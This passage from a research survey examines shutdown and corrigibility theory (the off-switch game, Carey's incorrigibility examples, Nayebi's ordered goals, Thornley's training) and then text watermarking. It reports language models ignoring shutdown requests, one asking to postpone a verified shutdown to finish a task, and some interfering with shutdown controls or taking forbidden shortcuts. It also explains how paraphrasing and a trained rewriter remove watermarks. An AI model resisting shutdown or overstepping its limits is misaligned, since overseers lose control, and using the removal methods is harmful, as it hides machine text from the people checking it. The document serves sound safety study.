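The left-hand side of each inequality is the expected value of waiting, and the right-hand sides are the expected values of acting and of switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human will then stop some harmful actions and allow some good ones.

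For example, suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The result depends on the link between the human's choice and *U*. If the off switch were a random hazard, like lightning, waiting could never be worth more than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to utility indifference, where the agent learns nothing from a press about whether its goal is right.

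### What happens as the robot becomes more confident

People sometimes make the wrong choice. If the human does so with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is 99% sure of the +10 is much less tolerant of mistakes.

| | Robot 60% sure of +10 | Robot 99% sure of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 9.8 |
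| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 6 − 10*e* | 9.9 − 10*e* |
| Waiting beats acting if *e* is below | 0.4 | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot waits only if it thinks the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The benefit of waiting for a perfect human also falls, from 4 to 0.1. If the delay from asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.1, the confident robot won't ask even a perfect human.

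The effect of high confidence also depends on the stakes. If the 1% case were a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, acting would be worth −0.1 on average, and the robot would wait even for a human who was wrong almost half the time. A robot can be nearly sure of itself and still defer if it recognizes how bad the unlikely case would be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when the robot waits for such a person. If its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only when

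|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With β = 1 and σ = 2, the limit is 2, so a robot that expects the action to be worth 1 waits. If it then learns enough to halve σ, the limit falls to 0.5. The robot stops waiting, although neither its estimate of the action's value nor the human's reliability has changed.

Designers could keep a robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

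### Which human errors matter

A human supervisor can approve a bad action or block a good one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows these errors to have different probabilities and the robot's beliefs to take any form. The robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the human chooses correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when the expected harm the human prevents is greater than the expected benefit they block by mistake.

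At these stakes, this rule can make the robot that is 99% sure defer to a lax supervisor and bypass a careful one. Suppose one supervisor approves every good action and half of the bad ones. Waiting for this person is worth 9.9 − 0.05 = 9.85, slightly more than the 9.8 from acting, so the robot waits. A second supervisor blocks every bad action and 2% of the good ones. Waiting for them is worth only about 9.7, so the robot acts without asking, although anyone worried about the robot would rather have this second supervisor in charge.

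If a robot is completely certain of *U*, even a tiny chance of human error will stop it waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds much the same in a version where the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates *U* from it. In that version, if the human is only partly rational, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about *U*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every refusal to defer as a failure. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The example is persuasive because the car really does make better decisions than the toddler, but the theorem uses only the robot's belief about who makes better decisions.

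### When the robot has information the human lacks

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational and give both players the same payoff. In their main example, somebody wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

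| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 can't tell whether running the code would gain 3 or lose 5, so they switch the assistant off. A human with version 2.0 lets the code run. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The human responds as before, blocking the code on version 1.0 and allowing it on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant that shares the human's goals can therefore do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human.

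One remedy is for the assistant to tell the human which type of code it has. Always waiting would then be worth 2, because the human could block both harmful combinations and allow both useful ones. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the assistant can communicate everything it observes. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it wait less, and in some games changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

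Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, they can block the worst combination whenever the assistant asks about one type of code. The assistant's best plan is then to run the other type without asking.

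The examples are artificial, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. One objection is that a person might be happy with a robot that bypassed them to raise the person's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function may leave out some of what the person wants, so a plan can maximize it and still be undesirable. The concern is then with the payoff function itself rather than the robot's uncertainty about it.

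### When there is more than one robot

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether robots that would each wait if they were alone still wait when others are present. Their example is two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table gives the payoff to either system.

| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
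| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system alone prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4. But if it expects another system to act, acting is worth 3 and waiting only 2. Two systems with that expectation both act and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had waited. Both waiting is also a stable outcome, so the example shows that competition can undermine deference but not that it always will.

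The two countries in this example are rivals, but deference can also fail when every system has the same payoff as the human. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference survives if the effects of the systems' actions simply add up. It may fail if the actions interact. With σ = 1 and β = 1, a system on its own waits when the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5, so a system that expects 0.4 would wait. But if two systems acting together produced an extra 0.15, its action would be worth 0.55 once the other had decided to act, and it would act too. The model covers a single decision with no communication between the systems, and communicating first might help them coordinate.

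### When the programmers made a mistake

All these versions assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* are reasonable. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey considers a robot whose programmers made an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a more general model in which a robot tries to serve a human's goal while learning what that goal is.

Carey's robot can take a safe course worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot calculates the risky course's value as 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but both values it considers are higher than 1, so it takes the risky course whatever the human says and ignores an order to shut down. In half of the faulty cases,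 or 5% of all cases, the human loses 50. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can add to it.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey any shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe course and shut it down if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot has a route to its goal where no shutdown order can stop it, it takes that route. Offering a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then the working robot shuts down too and achieves nothing.

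Carey also examines a robot that tests itself. For a trial period it follows every order and checks whether its model of the human would have predicted them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys orders from then on. But if a bug makes the robot treat shutting down and some worse action as the same thing, it will predict the orders perfectly, pass the test, and afterwards perform the worse action whenever it should shut down.

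### Agents that are confidently wrong

The original worry was about agents that confidently pursue the wrong goal, and the worked example shows how the game handles one. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time and the robot is 99% sure that its action is worth +10 rather than −10. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. This is the right decision if its confidence is justified. But if the true probability is 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. The robot does the same calculation in both cases, so it also bypasses the human when the off switch would have been most useful.

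Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this. They warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and advise designers to represent an agent's uncertainty accurately. They also stress that even a highly confident robot never has a reason to disable its switch if the human is rational. Both points are correct for a robot with accurate beliefs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise makes deference conditional on the agent having well-calibrated uncertainty and seeing the human as fairly rational.

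Carey answers that people most need a shutdown button when the designers have made a mistake, and that the robot's uncertainty may be one of the things they got wrong. In his view the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". His position is stronger if the button is meant as a last resort, since a safeguard against design errors shouldn't stop working because of one. In his example, a single wrong sign was enough to make it stop working.

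The original game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. MIRI's broader objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that once an AI has learned all it can about human preferences by observing people, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if its programmers set up the learning badly.

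*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) is an essay about this dispute between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but it has no doubt about making paperclips. People could correct its choice of colour, but its uncertainty gives it no reason to listen when they object to the paperclips.

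Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that had learned people's preferences correctly would not need an off switch. Russell and his co-authors on the original game don't go quite that far. They point out that a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly might still lack a fact that the person has, such as one that makes its plan disastrous, which would be a reason to keep the switch. But the argument still assumes that the robot has learned the right preferences and knows that it may lack facts. Many researchers want a shutdown button because they doubt that anyone can guarantee this.

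The off-switch game is a good explanation of why a well-designed assistant would accept correction, but it offers little protection if the design is bad. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if the system's goal and beliefs are wrong. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to damage or avoid it. Carey thinks this is feasible within CIRL but doesn't construct it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites another approach, by Nayebi, that ranks an agent's goals in strict order of priority and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

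## Shutdown guarantees and trained language models

Utility indifference and the off-switch game both assume that designers can write down an agent's utility function or its beliefs. A language model has no part where they could do this. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can identify which numbers encode its goal, if it has one.

Armstrong's correction term is the difference between two of the agent's expected utilities, so using it requires calculating them. Developers could add a similar term to the training reward, but a reward only determines which behaviour training reinforces. A model that never gained anything by avoiding shutdown during training might still avoid it in a situation that training didn't cover.

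The off-switch game has a similar difficulty, since developers can't directly specify a trained network's uncertainty about human preferences. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the approach seems to need an agent that already aims to serve the user's interests.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible algorithms are easier to test. In a 2017 experiment that Thornley and colleagues cite, an agent trained with a method related to Q-learning allowed interruption, but one trained with a policy-gradient method learned to resist it. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly, and developers commonly use them to train language models.

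### Nayebi's ordered goals

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), replaces the single utility function with five:

1. **Deference:** the agent scores +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness:** it scores +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
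4. **Caution:** it loses points for actions that change which other goals remain achievable.
5. **Task:** it scores between −*B* and *B* for ordinary usefulness.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. Suppose *B* is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the agent acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 20 points on deference and can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, caution and the task together. Nayebi proves that in a single round the agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch working and tell the truth. This holds whatever the human knows, because waiting earns its own reward, so the result avoids the problem that Garber and colleagues found in the partially observable game.

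A further theorem allows for imperfect learning. If the learned total is never wrong by more than ε₁, and the agent's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε₂, then

probability of a violation ≤ *C* × (ε₂ + 4ε₁),

where *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and a caution penalty of at least 0.5 for any irreversible step, *C* is 3.2. Keeping violations below 1% then requires the learned total to be accurate to within 0.0008, on a scale that spans more than 40 points.

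The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, the kind of average that training normally reduces. But the theorem requires a limit on the error in *every* possible history, including ones that training never reached. Goodhart's law does little damage when that condition holds, but nobody knows how to establish it for a language model. The system would need a reliable judge of whether each of its statements is true, a forecast of what would have happened if it had done nothing, and a test of whether its switch still works. Developers who had all three, accurate in every case, would already have solved much of the safety problem.

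The theorem for many rounds is stricter still. It requires every gap between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with γ, the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Together with the conditions on the weights, this means γ must be below 0.1. With γ this low, a factor in the bound on violations exceeds a billion by the tenth round. An agent working through a long programming task has to give future rounds far more weight than this, so the theorem has almost no bearing on it.

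Nayebi reports no experiments and writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". The theorems are more useful as a list of what engineers would have to measure.

### Training agents not to care when they stop

Thornley's theorems assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes, and he proposes training agents that can't. These agents should prefer better work to worse in the time they have, but have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

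Thornley argues that an agent that picks its shutdown time at random would not necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because a deployed agent seldom chooses its shutdown time outright. Its actions usually only make an early or late shutdown more or less likely. He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent without preferences between shutdown times will never give anything up to shift those probabilities.

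The training reward works by making repetition less profitable. The agent faces the same situation many times and can't tell one attempt from another. On attempt *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *N* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length of run, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the shorter of two lengths on all four attempts so far. On the fifth, another short run multiplies the reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while a long run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Since the agent doesn't know which attempt it is on, it can't alternate deliberately. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within it.

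They first trained simple agents that moved around small grids, collecting coins and pressing or ignoring a button that delayed shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On 7 October 2026 the group reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused its earlier language-model results, and it replaced those results with new experiments on larger models.

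The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four open models with roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 written questions about when to shut down and how well to do a task, and repeated the training five times for each reward function. They then tested the models on 500 questions of a new kind. In one, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown is early and 7 if it is late. An agent with no preference about shutdown times should decline because its work would be worse at either time, even though the expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5.

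The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model paid to change the shutdown time. In a follow-up test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Thornley's reward | Follow-up, ordinary reward | Follow-up, Thornley's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
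| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The reward had the intended effect on every model, but all four still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. Added randomness doesn't explain the whole effect, because it would push the rates towards 50%, but two models fell slightly below 50% in the follow-up. It is more uncertain what the questions measure, because each describes an imaginary shutdown and states the scores, so a model may treat it as arithmetic. Nobody ordered these models to stop.

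Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up too much. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses between them at random averages 51. The group's measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. The group acknowledges this but argues that such agents can still be useful in the uncertain conditions of real deployment, a claim it hasn't yet tested.

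The group also says this lack of preference might be as hard to instil reliably as good values, which would make it a poor safeguard against bad values. Thornley expects it to be easier, since a training program can detect exactly when a run ended and so reward the right behaviour accurately.

### How often language models fail to stop

In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Explaining that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Giving shutdown priority over "literally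 any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a shutdown request at one of ten points in recorded sessions of programming and other computer work, then recorded how each of seven models responded. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. In 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

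They also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they planted a shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read while working. The correct response to a planted request was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
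| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The figures in the table, all for Terminal-Bench 2, show why obedience alone would be a poor score. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request to shut down, but almost anyone able to edit a file could have stopped it.

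The failure rate also depended on the wording of the stop instruction. On Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature check, an order to stop with a warning that the model had nearly used up its token budget failed 31.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for an emergency halt attributed to a human overseer. With the check, the plain request "Stop now, please" failed most often in the developer sessions, at 2.7% overall and 18.2% for Qwen.

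In most of the responses counted as "failed to stop" on the two benchmarks, the model only issued the next command for its task, and the researchers didn't run that command. The percentages therefore measure how often models stop when asked, and can't show whether a model would actively resist being shut down.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested for more active rule-breaking. Ten models were given seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was forbidden in most versions. In some tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with shutdown controls. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none.

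### Self-preservation or confused instructions

Schlatter and colleagues asked their models to finish the problems and then announced a shutdown that would prevent it, so the models had two conflicting instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether this conflict explained the results. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival.

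The results with the signature check partly support this explanation. Fable 5's failures on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 23% to zero once it could verify the request, and Kimi K3's fell from 29.1% to 3.9%. In 38.6% of the remaining failures on that benchmark, the model still said the request looked suspicious.

Confusion doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of them came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues found that 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the dataset, included a statement that the task took priority. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but these statements suggest attachment to the task more than a wish to survive.

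### What the theory predicted and what reduced the failures

Attachment to the task is close to what Soares and colleagues predicted. If models continue because their work is unfinished, they should continue less often when the work has lost its value. Cancelling the task did produce the fewest failures in all three of Biyani and colleagues' main datasets. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a similar pattern. Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When shortcuts were permitted, models took them less often if they served no purpose. Raising the stakes made no difference, but the approved procedure nearly always worked in those runs, so models would have gained little from a shortcut.

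The theory doesn't explain why wording matters so much. An overseer's emergency halt leaves the work as unfinished as a plain request to stop does, yet in the developer sessions the halt failed 0.4% of the time and the plain request 2.7%. Thornley's first theorem also concerns agents that *reliably* prevent shutdown, and most models in these tests complied almost every time. Thorstad's idea of preferences that depend on a request fits these models better. Defenders can fairly reply that the theorems are about more capable agents with more stable goals, but in that case today's failures are only weak evidence for the theorems.

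The large reductions came from clearer instructions and a way to verify who was asking, neither of which depends on a correction term or on uncertainty about human values. Thornley's training method is the only case here in which a theorem about shutdown led to a change in how language models answer, and so far it has changed only their answers to written questions. Thornley's group plans to test it on agents carrying out tasks, including in Terminal-Bench, where Biyani and colleagues measured some of the highest failure rates.

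## Text watermarks: detection guarantees and removal by paraphrasing

The concern behind text watermarks is how to tell machine text from human text when someone is trying to hide the difference. The adversary is again a person, such as a student who hands in an essay that a language model wrote or a company that posts thousands of machine-written reviews.

Software that guesses from style alone whether a model wrote a text is unreliable. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found several such detectors were biased against non-native writers of English. A *watermark* is a statistical signal that a developer places in text as the model generates it, and a detector with the key can find it. Watermarking turns the concern into a formal problem with exact error rates.

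### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible. According to law firm Loyens & Loeff's guide *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older ones ended on 2 December. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

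The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to comply. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* reports that about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* adds that providers must forbid users to remove the marks. The watermarking requirement doesn't cover standard editing help, and the Commission's guidelines exclude source code.

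Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide. According to Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, the watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, and by 8 November Anthropic had also listed two of its older models as marked. In August, the page on the subject from OpenAI, another signatory, listed marks for images and audio but none for text.

### How a green list marks text

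Much of the research starts from a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. Each time the model is about to produce a token, the system does the following:

1. It feeds the previous token into a secret function, which sets a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
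3. The system adds a fixed bonus δ to the model's score for every green token, and the model then picks a token in the usual way.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and many words would do equally well, the chance of a green one rises from 25% to 71%. But a red word that had a 99% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", still appears at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects words that had likely alternatives.

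The detector doesn't need the model. It reconstructs the green list at every position and counts the green tokens, |*s*|. For a text of *T* tokens, the score is

*z* = (|*s*| − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, chance gives 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 100, *z* is 50/6.1, or about 8.2, far above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. Now suppose somebody rewrites the text and 62 green tokens remain. Then *z* is about 2.0, and the detector no longer flags it.

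### What researchers have proved, and against whom

The strongest guarantee is about false alarms. Someone who writes without knowing the lists has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4, so a university that checked a million such essays would expect to wrongly accuse about 30 people. Repetition can raise this rate, because a green pair of words counts again each time the writer uses it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues solve this by counting each pair once.

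This guarantee covers text written without knowledge of the lists, whether or not a person wrote it. A low score can come from a person, a model with no watermark, a model whose watermark uses another key, or marked text that somebody has rewritten. A high score is ambiguous too. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledges its mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text, since people also use the model to proofread and translate their own writing. Somebody may also have forged the mark.

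Kirchenbauer and colleagues also estimated how often the detector misses watermarked text that has not been altered. With half the vocabulary green, it caught 98.4% of 200-token passages. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few choices, typically because it was repeating memorized text.

Another guarantee is *undetectability*, which Christ, Gunn and Zamir introduced for language models in 2023. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the marked model's output from the ordinary model's with any realistic amount of computation. As Zhang and colleagues note, such a mark can't lower the average quality of the text. A green list has no such guarantee, because it makes some words noticeably more common after others. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) present a practical scheme and a theoretical one. They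 claim formal undetectability only for the theoretical scheme, under cryptographic assumptions.

Undetectability protects against someone who studies the model's output to learn about the mark, but not against someone who rewrites the text, because rewriting it doesn't require knowing whether a mark is there.

Regulators may want outsiders to be able to check that a company marks its text, which can be difficult without the key. Desyatirikov ran a published watermark test that requires no key on a Claude model that Anthropic says is marked. The test did not find the mark in any of ten set-ups. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the tokens before it have already occurred in the same order, and Desyatirikov showed on a small local model that the test fails if the system also counts the user's prompt as earlier text. It is unknown whether Claude works this way. A redesigned test did find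 a pattern in the marked model that two unmarked ones lacked, but the result was "inconclusive" under the planned criteria because the marked model had refused 44% of the requests and its refusals were unevenly spread. For now, an outsider without the key can't treat a negative test as evidence that a company has failed to mark its text.

### Why a paraphrase exceeds an edit bound

The guarantees about removal assume a limit on how many tokens the attacker changes, much as a norm bound limits changes to pixels. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, with half the vocabulary on the green list. An attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn two tokens red, the new one and the one after it, whose list depends on it. At most 400 tokens become red, which leaves *z* at 6.3 or higher. They estimate that removing the watermark from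 a long text generally requires changing at least about a quarter of its tokens.

In the 200-token example, the bonus version starts with fewer green tokens (100). An attacker who doesn't know the lists and replaces scattered words at random removes one green token for every two changes on average. Getting down to 74, just below the threshold, would take about 52 changes, again roughly a quarter of the text.

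*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) states the underlying condition more generally: the detector needs a long enough stretch of text that is close to something the marked model wrote. "Close" here refers to the wording, and a paraphrase keeps the meaning while changing the wording. Compare these two sentences:

- The committee postponed the vote because two members were ill.
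- Two members were sick, so the committee put off voting.

A reader learns the same thing from both. But the first has ten words, and turning it into the second takes ten single-word edits. Only three of its nine pairs of neighbouring words remain in the second ("the committee", "two members" and "members were"), so a detector that looks at pairs can use only those three.

An edit bound also covers changes that no cheat would make. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, designed a watermark that doesn't alter the model's word frequencies, up to a limit on how much text it generates. On two models, they could still detect it in 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them, which would leave the text close to gibberish. On a third model, which follows instructions and has fewer choices in what it writes, they could detect the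 watermark in only about a quarter of the unedited responses, and some automated paraphrasing weakened it further. Like the bound on pixels, the edit bound allows changes that ruin the text and excludes changes that a reader would accept.

### Tests with people and machines

The best evidence that watermarks can survive attack comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to remove the watermark from passages while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and gave $100 gift certificates to the best performers. The students paraphrased well, but the detector still identified their text after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

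This is because few people rewrite every phrase, and the small traces left behind add up. In the worked example, 62 of 200 tokens are green, or 31%, compared with 25% by chance. If a longer text keeps that share, *z* grows with the square root of its length and reaches 4 at about 830 tokens. So rewriting that hides the watermark in a 150-word passage would fail to hide it in an essay of a little over 600 words. That helps a teacher more than a website that wants to filter short reviews. The European code begins to require a mark at 200 tokens, the length of the worked example.

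Machine paraphrases were easier to detect than the students'. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen marked text higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or a specialized model, that chance was above 85% for texts of about 200 tokens and above 90% for 600. A detector can do well on this measure and still miss many marked texts when it is set to flag almost no unmarked ones.

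Unlike these paraphrasers, the one in *RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was trained to remove watermarks. It was a small model, with 3 billion parameters, and needed only 100 short watermarked samples and no access to the detector. On texts of 1,500 tokens, it removed the watermark 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.75% for GPT-4o. The average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.92, and researchers regard anything above 0.7 as an expert paraphrase.

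The 98.5% figure is for Unigram, a scheme that uses the same green list throughout a text. A fixed list may be easier to learn to avoid than one that changes with every word, so the figure can't be assumed to be typical, although Huang and colleagues report that the attack was broadly effective across ten schemes. The result does show that length alone doesn't make a watermark detectable, because if a rewriter brings the share of green words down to chance, a longer text provides no more evidence of the watermark. The gap between 6.75% and 98.5% resembles what Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted their attacks to jailbreak defences.

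Huang and colleagues propose a better definition of robustness. A text's *adaptive robustness radius* is the largest change in meaning within which the detector still catches every paraphrase the attacker could produce. This is much closer to the concern, but nobody can compute it directly, so they instead use a statistical distance between the rewriter's output and the marked model's output. They prove that the average detection score stays above the threshold within a certain distance. But a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still be far from the marked output by this measure, so their proof is again about wording.

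### Why a watermark can't stop everyone

Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of change, from strong ones, which no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without clearly damaging the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two premises hold.

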